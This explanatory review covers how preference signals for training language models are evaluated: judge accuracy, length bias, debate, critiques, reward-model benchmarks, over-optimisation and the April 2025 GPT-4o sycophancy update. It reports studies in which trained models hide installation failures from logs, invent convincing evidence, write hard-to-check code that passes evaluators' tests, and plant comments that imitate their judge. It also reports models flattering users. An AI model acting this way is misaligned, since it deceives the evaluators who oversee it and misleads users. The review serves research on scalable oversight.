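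AI judges are particularly hard to rely on when failures are rare. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge to test whether a policy's failure rate is below a set limit. If the limit is 5 percent and the judge flags 80 percent of failures and 10 percent of good responses, a policy exactly at the limit would have 13.5 percent of its responses flagged. Because the judge's error rates are only estimates, the highest flagged share that passes must be lower than that, about 9.9 percent if the estimates come from 200 trusted labels, ten of them failures. A perfect policy would still have 10 percent of its responses flagged, so it would pass only about half the time. If people instead checked 200 of its responses and found no failures, they could conclude that its failure rate was below 1.5 percent.

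### How many trusted labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues asked how much any correction method could achieve when the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges. This is the usual situation when a developer tests a new model that may be the best available.

Suppose the new model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge is right about 900 of the 1,000 answers. The judge then makes as many mistakes as there are failures to find. How much its verdicts help depends on which mistakes it makes:

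| The judge's 100 mistakes | Answers it flags | Real failures among them | Value of each trusted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| All missed failures | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Half missed failures, half false alarms | 100 | 50 | 1.25 |
| All false alarms | 200 | 100 | 1.8 |

The last column shows how many trusted labels used alone would be worth as much as one trusted label combined with unlimited verdicts from the judge. It equals 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is now the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Even in the best case, half the flagged answers are fine, so the developer still needs people to find out what share of the flags is correct.

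Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it judges, adding AI labels can at most halve the number of trusted labels needed. However many AI labels the developer adds, 500 trusted labels are then at best as useful as 1,000 would be alone. In their experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons, the reduction was usually smaller. With plain verdicts, it exceeded a factor of two only when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The models date from 2024, but the proof doesn't depend on the choice of models.

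The limit applies to measuring a model's average score, and it assumes that judging an answer is about as hard as giving one. When judging is much easier, a judge can save more trusted labels. If it makes a quarter as many mistakes as the model, each trusted label can be as useful as up to eight without the judge. The limit also applies to people, so badly instructed crowdworkers who are less accurate than the model save no more expert labels than an AI judge would.

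A judge can agree closely with trusted labels and still rank models wrongly. If it agrees with them 90 percent of the time, it can overstate or understate a model's score by up to ten points, and it may overstate one model's score while understating another's. Without further information, a developer could trust its ranking of two models only if their scores differed by more than 20 points.

A judge can even reverse a ranking. Suppose it grades yes-or-no answers by comparing them with its own, and every model is right wherever the judge is right. The models then differ only on questions the judge got wrong. The judge marks correct answers to those questions as wrong, so the best model receives the lowest score.

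Choosing more carefully which pairs people label can save some work. To estimate how closely a judge's scores follow human scores, Unell and colleagues draw 20 random samples and compute how well the judge's scores agree with other AI models' scores in each one. People then label only the sample whose level of agreement is closest to that of the whole dataset. On average, this method needed 32.5 percent fewer human labels than random sampling. It doesn't contradict the limit, because it measures the judge's reliability rather than a model's average score, and it accepts some bias in return for a smaller typical error.

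### Telling bias from quality

Xu and colleagues prove that a judge's verdicts alone are not enough to separate length bias from quality. Many developers try to do this without trusted labels by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the verdicts, adding a term for the difference in length, and treating what remains as quality.

Suppose a judge prefers a long answer to a short one 73 percent of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 1. The long answer may be better by 1 and the judge may ignore length. Or the answers may be equally good and the judge may add 1 for length. Quality and length may also each account for part of the gap. Comparing more answers doesn't show which explanation is right, because each new answer has its own unknown quality. Adding any amount to the quality of every long answer and subtracting the same amount from the judge's length bonus leaves the predicted percentage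 for every pair unchanged.

Xu and colleagues changed the assumed length bias and refitted the quality scores on 48 sets of real verdicts. The fit did not get worse at all, even with 26 times as many comparisons, so they could not determine the length bias from the verdicts alone. Position bias can be measured by showing the judge the same pair in both orders.

The usual correction still produces a number because it assumes that quality is unrelated to length, and so it counts any part of the scores that rises with length as bias. That assumption was true by design in the sets of 30 answers, where the correction helped the cheaper judges a great deal. It was roughly true in the misleading subsets of LLMBar, where correcting for length and format raised GPT-4o-mini's agreement with people from 58 to 86 percent in one case and from 63 to 80 percent in another. However, that correction was fitted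 to the human labels, so it had outside information.

When longer answers are better, correcting for length also removes some of the real difference in quality. On SummEval, a set of summaries with human scores, longer summaries tended to score higher, and the correction reduced the share of the best summaries found from 52 to 43 percent. On Nectar, a set of chatbot answers, the share fell from 58 to 52 percent. Nectar is weaker evidence because its reference ranking comes from GPT-4, which may favour longer answers. In simulations, the correction began to do harm when the correlation between length and quality reached about 0.45, though this threshold ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the settings.

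### Getting the missing information

One solution is to write each answer in a short and a long version with the same content. The two versions are then equally good, so any preference the judge has for the long one measures its length bias. With 40 such pairs, Xu and colleagues could estimate this bias well without assuming anything about how length relates to quality in general. They did have to assume that the extra words added nothing to an answer's quality. This is safe for empty clauses inserted by a researcher, but not for a worked example that helps a student follow an explanation.

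Another solution is to collect a small number of trusted labels and apply the correction only if the corrected verdicts agree with them at least as well as the raw verdicts do. Xu and colleagues tested this rule 6,000 times for each number of trusted labels. With five labels, it wrongly turned the correction on twice. With ten or more, it never did, but the tests used only 60 separate sets of answers, so the true error rate could still be as high as 6 percent of sets. Even with 40 trusted labels, the rule turned the correction on in only 59 percent of the cases where it would have helped.

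Xu and colleagues suggest that a stronger AI judge could provide these labels, which is how 40 of them can cost 14 cents. This works for elaboration because the strongest judges in their test mostly ignored it. It would probably fail for citations, because GPT-5.5 favoured them more than DeepSeek V4-Flash did, so its labels would tend to confirm a cheaper judge's bias. A developer therefore has to test the stronger judge for the same bias before using it to check another, either with paired versions or with labels from people who have checked the content.

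## Comparing outputs that the evaluator cannot fully assess

An annotator can read every word, follow the instructions and still prefer the wrong response. Some of the behaviour may be hidden, the mathematics may be too hard, or the annotator may have ten minutes for a check that needs an hour. More annotators won't help if they all lack the same information, and an AI judge weaker than the policy has the same limitations. Training adds to the problem because the policy can raise its score by making its failures harder to see.

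### How a policy learns to hide errors

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe an agent that installs a graphics driver and then CUDA, a toolkit that needs the driver. The evaluator sees only the log. If the agent installs CUDA normally, the log shows whether the installation succeeded. If it adds an option that discards error messages, a failed installation leaves no trace in the log. The agent can also stop after installing the driver, which produces the same log as a hidden failure.

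Suppose an agent gets 1 point for installing the driver and 10 more for getting CUDA to work, but loses 5 if the CUDA installation fails and 1 more if it hides the failure. An evaluator who sees no trace of CUDA in the log thinks it equally likely that the agent hid a failure (a total of −5) and that it never tried (a total of 1). The evaluator therefore values the log at −2, the average of the two totals.

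| After the driver is in place | Log entry for CUDA | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA works | Success | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA fails, agent reports it | Error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA fails, agent hides it | None | −5 | −2 |
| Agent doesn't try | None | 1 | −2 |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, this evaluator prefers the hidden failure to the reported one 88 percent of the time. Someone who knew what had happened would prefer the reported one 73 percent of the time. A reward model fitted to the evaluator's labels learns the apparent values. If half of all installations succeed, a policy that reports failures averages 3.5 points in both true and apparent value. A policy that hides them averages 3 points in true value but 4.5 in apparent value. Training therefore selects the policy that hides failures, and more labels make that choice more certain.

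Hiding failures works because the evaluator doesn't know how the policy behaves. An evaluator who knew that this agent always tries to install CUDA and always hides failures would treat a silent log as a failure worth −5. In the example, reporting failures becomes the better strategy once the evaluator thinks a silent log is more than 83 percent likely to conceal one.

An overly suspicious evaluator also causes problems. If CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, the agent should stop after the driver and collect its 1 point. But an evaluator who is 90 percent sure that a silent log hides a failure values stopping at −4.4. The policy therefore learns to attempt the installation and report the result, which averages −2.5, only because the report shows the evaluator that no failure was hidden. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and they call the hiding of errors deceptive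 inflation. They prove that training must select a policy that shows at least one of the two when events fully determine what the evaluator sees and the policies that look best to the evaluator are not actually the best. The result also covers DPO, because it learns from the same labels.

### When it helps to know what the evaluator believes

A developer who knows how evaluators interpret a silent log can look for rewards that would produce the labels given those beliefs. In a second example from Lang and colleagues, the agent installs Python and then NumPy, and the normal installation logs only failures. A silent log can mean that NumPy works or that the agent never tried to install it. The developer can work out from the other logs what stopping after Python is worth, say 1 point. If evaluators who see a silent log think success is 90 percent likely and value the log at 5.5, a silent success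 must be worth 6, because 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5. The labels then determine the right policy.

This doesn't work for the CUDA example. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so the labels determine only the average value of the two cases. If evaluators think both cases are equally likely, values of 11 and 11 fit the labels, but so do 31 with error messages off and −9 with them on. If the fitting procedure picks the second pair, the developer will train the agent to hide errors, even with a perfect model of the evaluator and unlimited labels.

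Lang and colleagues tried the correction on four versions of these examples with a simulated evaluator. It found the best policy in three, while the ordinary method found it in none. In one of the three, the labels did not determine the answer, and the researchers attributed the success to luck. They also prove that without such ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the estimated rewards. But nobody knows, even roughly, the beliefs of real annotators reading logs of several thousand lines. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) adds that the estimate may fail once training changes the policy, as the reward model did in Pong.

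### Testing with hidden answers

To measure how often evaluators are misled, experimenters choose questions whose answers they know and the evaluators don't, as with golden questions. The evaluators judge the policy's outputs before and after training, and the experimenters compare the share of outputs that evaluators accept with the share that are correct. If acceptance rises and correctness doesn't, the policy has become more convincing without becoming better. The same design can test a remedy. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trace this design to Cotra (2021) and to Bowman and colleagues (2022), who called it sandwiching and had less expert people try to match experts with a model's help.

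In the best-known human study of this kind, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on two tasks. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The reference answers came from three to five people who had read the story without a time limit. In the second, the model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed every one of about 34 tests.

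The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, hired through the freelance website Upwork, and 10 students who knew Python. They had three minutes to judge an answer, with access to the story, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests. They didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. The researchers used two reward models for the story questions, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and one on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programs, the reward was for passing the two easiest tests.

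| | Stories, task-specific reward model | Stories, general reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Change in correctness | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Lack of effort doesn't explain the change. Evaluators used their full three minutes on the stories. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. After training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and contained more convincing invented evidence. Its wrong programs had fewer separate functions, were harder to read, and often passed all the tests that evaluators wrote. One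 such program passed only 27 percent of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's program passed 58 percent but failed the evaluator's first test.

### What later work found

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) reports, from an examination of the original paper's code, that the policy received only about the first 480 tokens of stories that average 5,000. In 86 to 88 percent of cases, the shortened text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models were given the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but none of the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it.

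Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, full stories and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and higher scores no longer came with lower accuracy. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the score rose. The missing text alone therefore doesn't explain the original pattern. They re-ran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study.

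Their objections are serious for the story results. If a policy can't find the right answer and its reward model can't recognise it, the policy can learn little except how to persuade. Wen and colleagues told them that limiting the information was a deliberate part of the design, but the paper doesn't mention this. The objections weaken the programming result less, because the reward there did check correctness, though weakly. But the study's code also cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. The study is good evidence that people can be misled in this way, but it doesn't reliably show how often normal training misleads them.

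Two later experiments suggest that the effect isn't confined to faulty code. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how often people made poor decisions after talking to an AI assistant in a marketplace task. After RLHF, the assistant's paltering (misleading someone with true statements) did more harm than before, although its vague wording misled people less.

Kenton and colleagues trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as its judge. Although the judge read each solution in full, its approval kept rising after accuracy had begun to fall. The trained model learned to insert comments made to look like the judge's own, and about 90 percent of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30 percent complete. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

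The policy learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions side by side, as in ordinary preference labelling, than when it judged one alone, because it chose between solutions on grounds other than correctness. This is a single experiment in mathematics, but it is a reason to doubt that comparing answers makes them easier to check when checking is hard.

### Written critiques

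A critic, usually another model, writes down what is wrong with the output, and the evaluator reads this critique before choosing. The evaluator can then check particular objections instead of having to find every error unaided. This only works if the evaluator can tell a sound objection from a false one.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar case with people who judged whether sentences from Gemini's answers were factually accurate. It focused on the 280 sentences its AI fact-checker was least sure about. The fact-checker was right about 60 percent of these, and people working alone did better. Different groups saw different parts of the AI's work. People who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 86 percent of the time when the AI was right, compared with 71 percent for people without help. When the AI was wrong, they did significantly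 worse than people without help. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and overall accuracy didn't measurably improve.

Jain and colleagues describe a similar limit in a 2024 study of CriticGPT, a model that finds faults in AI output. CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. A critic that never changes during training may also be of little use, since the policy can learn to evade it. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, a fixed critic worked no better than having no critic.

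### Debate

In a debate, one player defends an answer, another attacks it, and a weaker judge decides who is right. Proponents hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose, so that the defender does best by being correct.

Kenton and colleagues trained a single model to act as both solver and critic. The solver wrote a solution, and the critic read it and wrote a short attack. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. Training used the true answers only in a separate run, which rewarded correct answers directly and served as an upper reference point.

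| Training signal | Best accuracy on new problems | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Fell |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Held steady |
| True answers | 77.3% | Held steady |

The critic closed about 45 percent of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. The gain of two percentage points is small, but the steadiness matters more because, without known answers, a developer can't see when accuracy peaks and so can't stop training at the right moment.

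The benefit depended on careful design. When the critic had no length limit, it won almost every debate by overwhelming the judge with text, so the researchers limited it to 50 to 150 words. They think that without such restrictions, debate training teaches critics to exploit the judge by default. But a short limit prevents the critic from explaining a subtle error properly. Kenton and colleagues report that a parallel study by Wells and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy rose but critics won with spurious objections.

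The researchers also weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting it to 50 words. The critic then invented quotations and accused the solver of misreading the question, and the judge was easily swayed. When the solver was allowed to reply, accuracy recovered almost to the level of the normal judge with a critic. Allowing a reply had made no difference with the normal judge.

A separate test raises doubts about the central hope. When the researchers rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the truth, whether or not the solver was right, the critic improved only slowly, although it could learn to recognise correct solutions itself. Human evaluators also gained little from a simpler kind of debate in the fact-checking study. People who read one AI argument for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate" did no better than people without help, though seeing both arguments kept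 them from relying too much on a wrong verdict.

### Splitting the task

An evaluator who can't judge a long output all at once may be able to judge it in parts. For example, a person who can't assess a ten-page report could check each of its claims against a source, and a helper could then combine the results. This assumes that the parts can be judged separately and that correct parts make a correct whole. The second assumption can fail when every fact in a report is accurate but the report omits one that would overturn its conclusion.

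Two of the recent experiments involved splitting an output into smaller parts, but neither isolated the effect of splitting. Jain and colleagues' AI fact-checker divided each sentence into separate claims and looked for evidence on each. On its own, it judged 87.7 percent of all 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 80.6 percent for a majority vote of unaided people. But on the 280 hard sentences, people who saw the list of claims and the AI's reasoning about each didn't do significantly better than people did without help.

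Kenton and colleagues instead told the solver to write its mathematics in short numbered steps. Accuracy peaked lower than in the ordinary run with the same judge, then fell quickly. They suspect the format took effort away from the mathematics. Splitting may work better when the evaluator's helper divides the finished output than when the policy has to write in pieces, but these experiments did not compare the two.

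### More time and better tools

The most direct remedy is to help evaluators find the information they are missing by giving them more time, the full record, or a search engine. In the Skywork project, search and AI tools accounted for most of the benefit of human labelling. This remedy works only if the missing information exists and the evaluator can understand it.

On the 280 hard sentences, Jain and colleagues got their best result by showing people only the AI's search results and selected quotations, without its reasoning or verdict. People's average accuracy rose from 69.3 to 73.3 percent. It rose from 71 to 79 percent when the AI's hidden verdict was right, and did not fall when the verdict was wrong. When the AI labeled the sentences it was confident about and people labeled the other 280 using this evidence, the combined labels were 91.3 percent accurate, compared with 87.7 percent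 for the AI alone.

Some of that gain may have come from practice. People could take part more than once, and by a third round, the average accuracy of unaided individuals on the full set had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. In that round, showing people the evidence made no measurable difference, and showing them the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. For a developer, keeping experienced annotators is probably better than giving new ones an assistant.

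There is less evidence on the effect of time alone. With three minutes per question, the evaluators in the 2024 study misjudged more than 40 percent of the untrained model's answers, compared with about half for random guessing. The people who supplied the reference answers had no time limit, but Wen and colleagues didn't vary the limit for the same evaluators. Since thorough checks are expensive, Lang and colleagues point to work on combining a few labels from people who see everything with many from people who see only part.

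### Training strong models on weaker labels

The remaining approach, called weak-to-strong generalisation, trains a stronger model on labels from a weaker source and relies on the model to learn the preferences those labels were meant to express. This can work when the errors in the labels are random, but the stronger model can also learn a consistent bias from them, such as a preference for citations.

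*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) tries to extract a cleaner signal from a weak model by comparing a 3-billion-parameter model before and after preference training. As the trained version writes an answer, the method favours words that preference training made more likely, which applies DPO's implicit reward one word at a time. A stronger model with 7 or 8 billion parameters first learns to imitate these answers. It then trains with the DPO loss on pairs that label each of these answers as better than one of the stronger model's own answers.

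Across two model families, the method improved average benchmark results by about 16.5 percent over the starting models and outperformed earlier weak-to-strong methods. The benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, measure which answers a judge prefers, not whether the answers are correct. The result therefore shows that a larger model can learn a preferred style of answering from a smaller one, but not that it learns to be right where the smaller one is wrong, which a test with hidden answers could show.

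### From known answers to unknown ones

Hidden-answer tests only work on questions that somebody can already answer. Developers most need these remedies for questions that no available person can answer, and those may be hard for different reasons than the test questions. For example, a program can check the single answer to a competition problem, but Kenton and colleagues warn that when the task is to weigh one harm against another, persuasive or flattering arguments may be much harder to tell from sound ones.

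The evaluators may differ as well. The judge and the policy in the debate experiment were similar models with similar training. A person supervising a system far more capable than any person might fail in ways that a slightly weaker model doesn't. Kenton and colleagues reply that developers may well use each generation of models to judge the next, which would make their experiment a closer match. People would still have to decide whether to trust the first judge in the chain.

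Experimenters can widen the gap between judge and policy, as they did by weakening the judge, and see whether a remedy still works. If the benefit shrinks steadily, that is a warning. If it doesn't, the remedy has passed a harder test, but the result applies only to gaps narrow enough that someone still knows the correct answers. Experimenters cannot calculate accuracy on open research questions from "45 percent of the gap" on competition problems. Developers could also record evaluators' verdicts on questions that will be answered later, such as whether a proposed drug works, and score the verdicts then. This might take years, and developers would have to train the policy in the meantime.

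## Testing the signal by the policy it produces

The most direct way to test a preference signal is to train a policy on it and see whether the policy improves on measures not used in training. With a reward model, this takes a full reinforcement learning run, so most developers first check how well the model ranks responses whose order they already know. This check can expose a bad reward model, but a reward model that passes it can still produce a bad policy.

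### Accuracy on labels and benchmarks

The simplest check uses labels held back from training. *Preference learning in shades of gray* tested ten baseline models on HH-RLHF, and all scored below 0.74 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Adding four features, including a response's length and whether it was a refusal, raised the best score to 0.84. But part of that gain may come from learning the annotators' biases, such as favoring long answers.

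Benchmarks get their labels from elsewhere. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, about 70 percent of them unpublished questions from real chatbot users. In most of the test, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25 percent. The table shows the leading reward model in the benchmark's ranking and a general language model used as a judge.

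| Domain | What a good response does | Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Contains no false claims | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | Obeys a rule such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | Reaches the right answer | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | Complies or refuses as it should | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Focus | Answers the question | 98.4 | 80.5 |
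| Ties | Is one of several correct answers | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | | 84.1 | 79.5 |

*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, October 2026) still described the Skywork model as state of the art. The factuality scores call for some caution because two language models decided which responses were accurate, and people only checked examples. A reward model that shares those models' mistakes would have them counted as correct.

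### Do better scores lead to better policies?

In best-of-n sampling, a policy writes n responses and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way with n = 16, on tasks that included mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The benchmark average correlated at 0.87 with performance on these tasks, so it is a good guide for this use.

The benchmark score was a much poorer guide for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same starting policy with PPO. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and a DPO policy trained on the same preference data averaged 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies about as good as the DPO one. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy, usually because they came from a different starting model than the policy did.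 Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to train their own model with a leading reward model's recipe instead of downloading the finished reward model.

Other studies found similarly weak links. According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse policies. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models and found that accuracy on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10 percent of the variation in policy quality. Accuracy on CARE, a benchmark about cultural knowledge, explained more than 60 percent.

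*R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasoning. On the HelpSteer3 data, plain accuracy correlated at 0.37 with the quality of the trained policies, while a score that also checked the reasoning correlated at 0.95. All the reward models were between 73 and 76 percent accurate, a narrow range that makes any correlation with accuracy hard to see. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) also claims to match trained policies more closely than other benchmarks do.

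In three of these four papers, the best-performing measure was the paper's own, so independent tests would be useful. Still, the results are consistent with a simple explanation, that a benchmark predicts well when its prompts and responses resemble those in training.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach badly

Accuracy counts every misranked pair equally, but some mistakes matter far more in training. Suppose a reward model ranks every pair correctly, except that it gives its highest score to one kind of bad response, which the policy produces once in 1,000 attempts. Its accuracy on random pairs is about 99.8 percent. But best-of-16 sampling selects the bad response for 1.6 percent of prompts, and best-of-1,000 sampling selects it for 63 percent.

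Reinforcement learning may take longer to find such a fault. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that an error on a rare enough response has almost no effect in a training run of limited length. But the probability below which this holds shrinks exponentially as the run gets longer, so a short trial run is weak evidence that a long one will be safe.

Some errors even help. In the simplest version of their model, training pushes each response up or down in proportion to

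probability of the response × (its reward − the policy's average reward).

Suppose the policy writes a mediocre answer worth 0.5 in 30 percent of cases, an excellent one worth 1 in 1 percent, and answers worth 0 the rest of the time. The average reward is 0.16. The push toward an answer is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average, which is 0.30 × 0.34 = 0.102 for the mediocre answer and 0.01 × 0.84 = 0.0084 for the excellent one. The mediocre answer therefore gets a push about 12 times as strong, and Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can get stuck near such answers for an arbitrarily long time. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre answer 0 would avoid this, although it would rank responses less accurately.

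They also designed versions of accuracy that weight each error by the harm it does in training. These usually tracked the quality of the trained policy better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak.

A reward model can also rank everything correctly and teach very slowly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as

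1 / (variance of the scores)^(1/3),

where the variance is taken over responses that the policy is likely to write. If the gaps between scores shrink to a tenth, the variance shrinks to a hundredth and this minimum time grows 4.6-fold. Multiplying all the scores by ten is no remedy if the developer then rescales them to a standard range, as is common. For example, a reward model might score gibberish far below sensible text but give all sensible answers nearly the same score. A policy that already writes sensibly would learn little from it, while a weaker policy could learn a lot.

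The best reward model depends on the policy being trained. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, Razin and colleagues found that training on an imperfect reward model with larger gaps between its scores for the policy's outputs could produce a better policy than training on the true reward.

### Ranking policies instead of responses

The policy preference alignment coefficient (PPAC) tests whether a reward model ranks whole policies correctly, without a training run for each reward model. In *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, Wang, Ou and colleagues developed it for robotics and other sequential tasks.

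The method starts from pairs of recorded behaviours and assumes that an expert produced every preferred one. It uses the expert's behaviour to estimate how good each action is if the expert takes over afterwards. It then trains a policy to imitate the rejected behaviours and improves this policy in steps, each time making the actions with higher estimates more likely. In theory, every new policy is better than the last, so their true order is known. The reward model scores sample runs from each policy, and PPAC is the average rank correlation between the order these scores give and the true one. A perfect match gives 1 and a reversed order gives −1. With five policies, swapping the best two would give 0.9.

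Wang and colleagues compared PPAC with a measure based on pairwise agreement, using rewards of known quality in two simulated tasks. In DoorKey, a character has to fetch a key and open a door, and in HalfCheetah, a robot has to run.

| Reward under test | Pairwise agreement, both tasks | PPAC, DoorKey | PPAC, HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus for an irrelevant goal | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
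| Large bonus for an irrelevant goal | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Uninformative reward | −1.00 | −0.94 | −0.93 |

The pairwise measure missed both irrelevant bonuses because the expert's runs still scored higher than the rejected ones. PPAC detected them because it included policies of intermediate quality.

The assumption about experts is a serious limitation because, in much language-model data, the same model wrote both the preferred and the rejected response, and neither is close to the best possible. Wang and colleagues also warn that the estimates become unreliable when data are scarce, and that a high score applies only to situations like those in the recordings.

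### How over-optimisation develops

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic measurements of over-optimisation. Human labels would have cost too much, so a 6-billion-parameter reward model supplied the "gold" score in place of people. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised responses against those models, and measured how the gold score changed.

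It rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

best-of-n: d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d),

where α and β depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the peak comes at d = α/2β, and the whole gain has gone by d = α/β. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, for instance, the best result comes at a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing among about 150 responses. Gao and colleagues worked out the first formula from data with up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

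Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped a great deal, but training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference. A KL penalty worked no better than stopping training earlier, although the researchers suspected that other settings might change this. Reinforcement learning also required far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so a KL limit found with one method doesn't apply to the other.

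These were GPT-3 models, but later work reports the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found the same rise and fall in methods such as DPO, which don't use a separate reward model. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the problem in RLHF, DPO and the selection of responses after training.

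Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a policy can safely move on a given number of comparisons. They derived that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of ln M and K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. The allowance should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data. Ten times as many comparisons justify an increase of only about 2.3 in K, and a developer who allows much more risks over-optimisation. The formula leaves out constants that differ between projects, so it shows how to adjust a limit that already works but not where to set the first one.

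In the experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied between 600 and 300,000 labels to models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The formula fitted the peak gains closely, and still fitted well with a third of the labels reversed at random. Each tenfold increase in data added slightly less gain than the one before. The experiments covered only best-of-n and a reweighting of existing responses, so it is not yet known whether the formula holds for human labels and full training runs.

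*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) in which true quality, instead of rising and then falling, can improve throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. A developer who measures quality at only two points could easily misread such a curve.

### Finding the point to stop

To test the signal, the developer saves copies of the policy at increasing distances from the starting point, for example at KL divergences of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Each copy answers the same set of new prompts, and a trusted source compares the answers without knowing which copy produced them. The developer then plots the trusted results beside the reward model's scores. If the score keeps rising after the trusted results have levelled off or fallen, the extra training is worthless or harmful, and the developer should go back to the best earlier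 copy.

Comparing two copies of the policy directly takes fewer labels than comparing each with the starting policy. Suppose one copy beats the starting policy 60 percent of the time and a later copy only 55 percent. To distinguish these rates with a margin of error of five points, the developer needs about 750 trusted labels for each copy, or 1,500 in total. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the later copy would win about 45 percent of direct comparisons with the earlier one, and about 370 labels in total are enough to distinguish that from an even split. After choosing a copy, the developer should measure it again on fresh prompts, because the best of five noisy results probably overstates the copy's true win rate.

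The trusted source must not share the reward model's biases. If both favour answers with citations, the two curves will rise together while the policy gets worse. The policy's text can also show signs of trouble. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* mentions long, confident answers that are no more helpful, and repeated rare words that earn high scores.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily, a tendency called sycophancy. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

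The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI initially assessed that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that it generally did.

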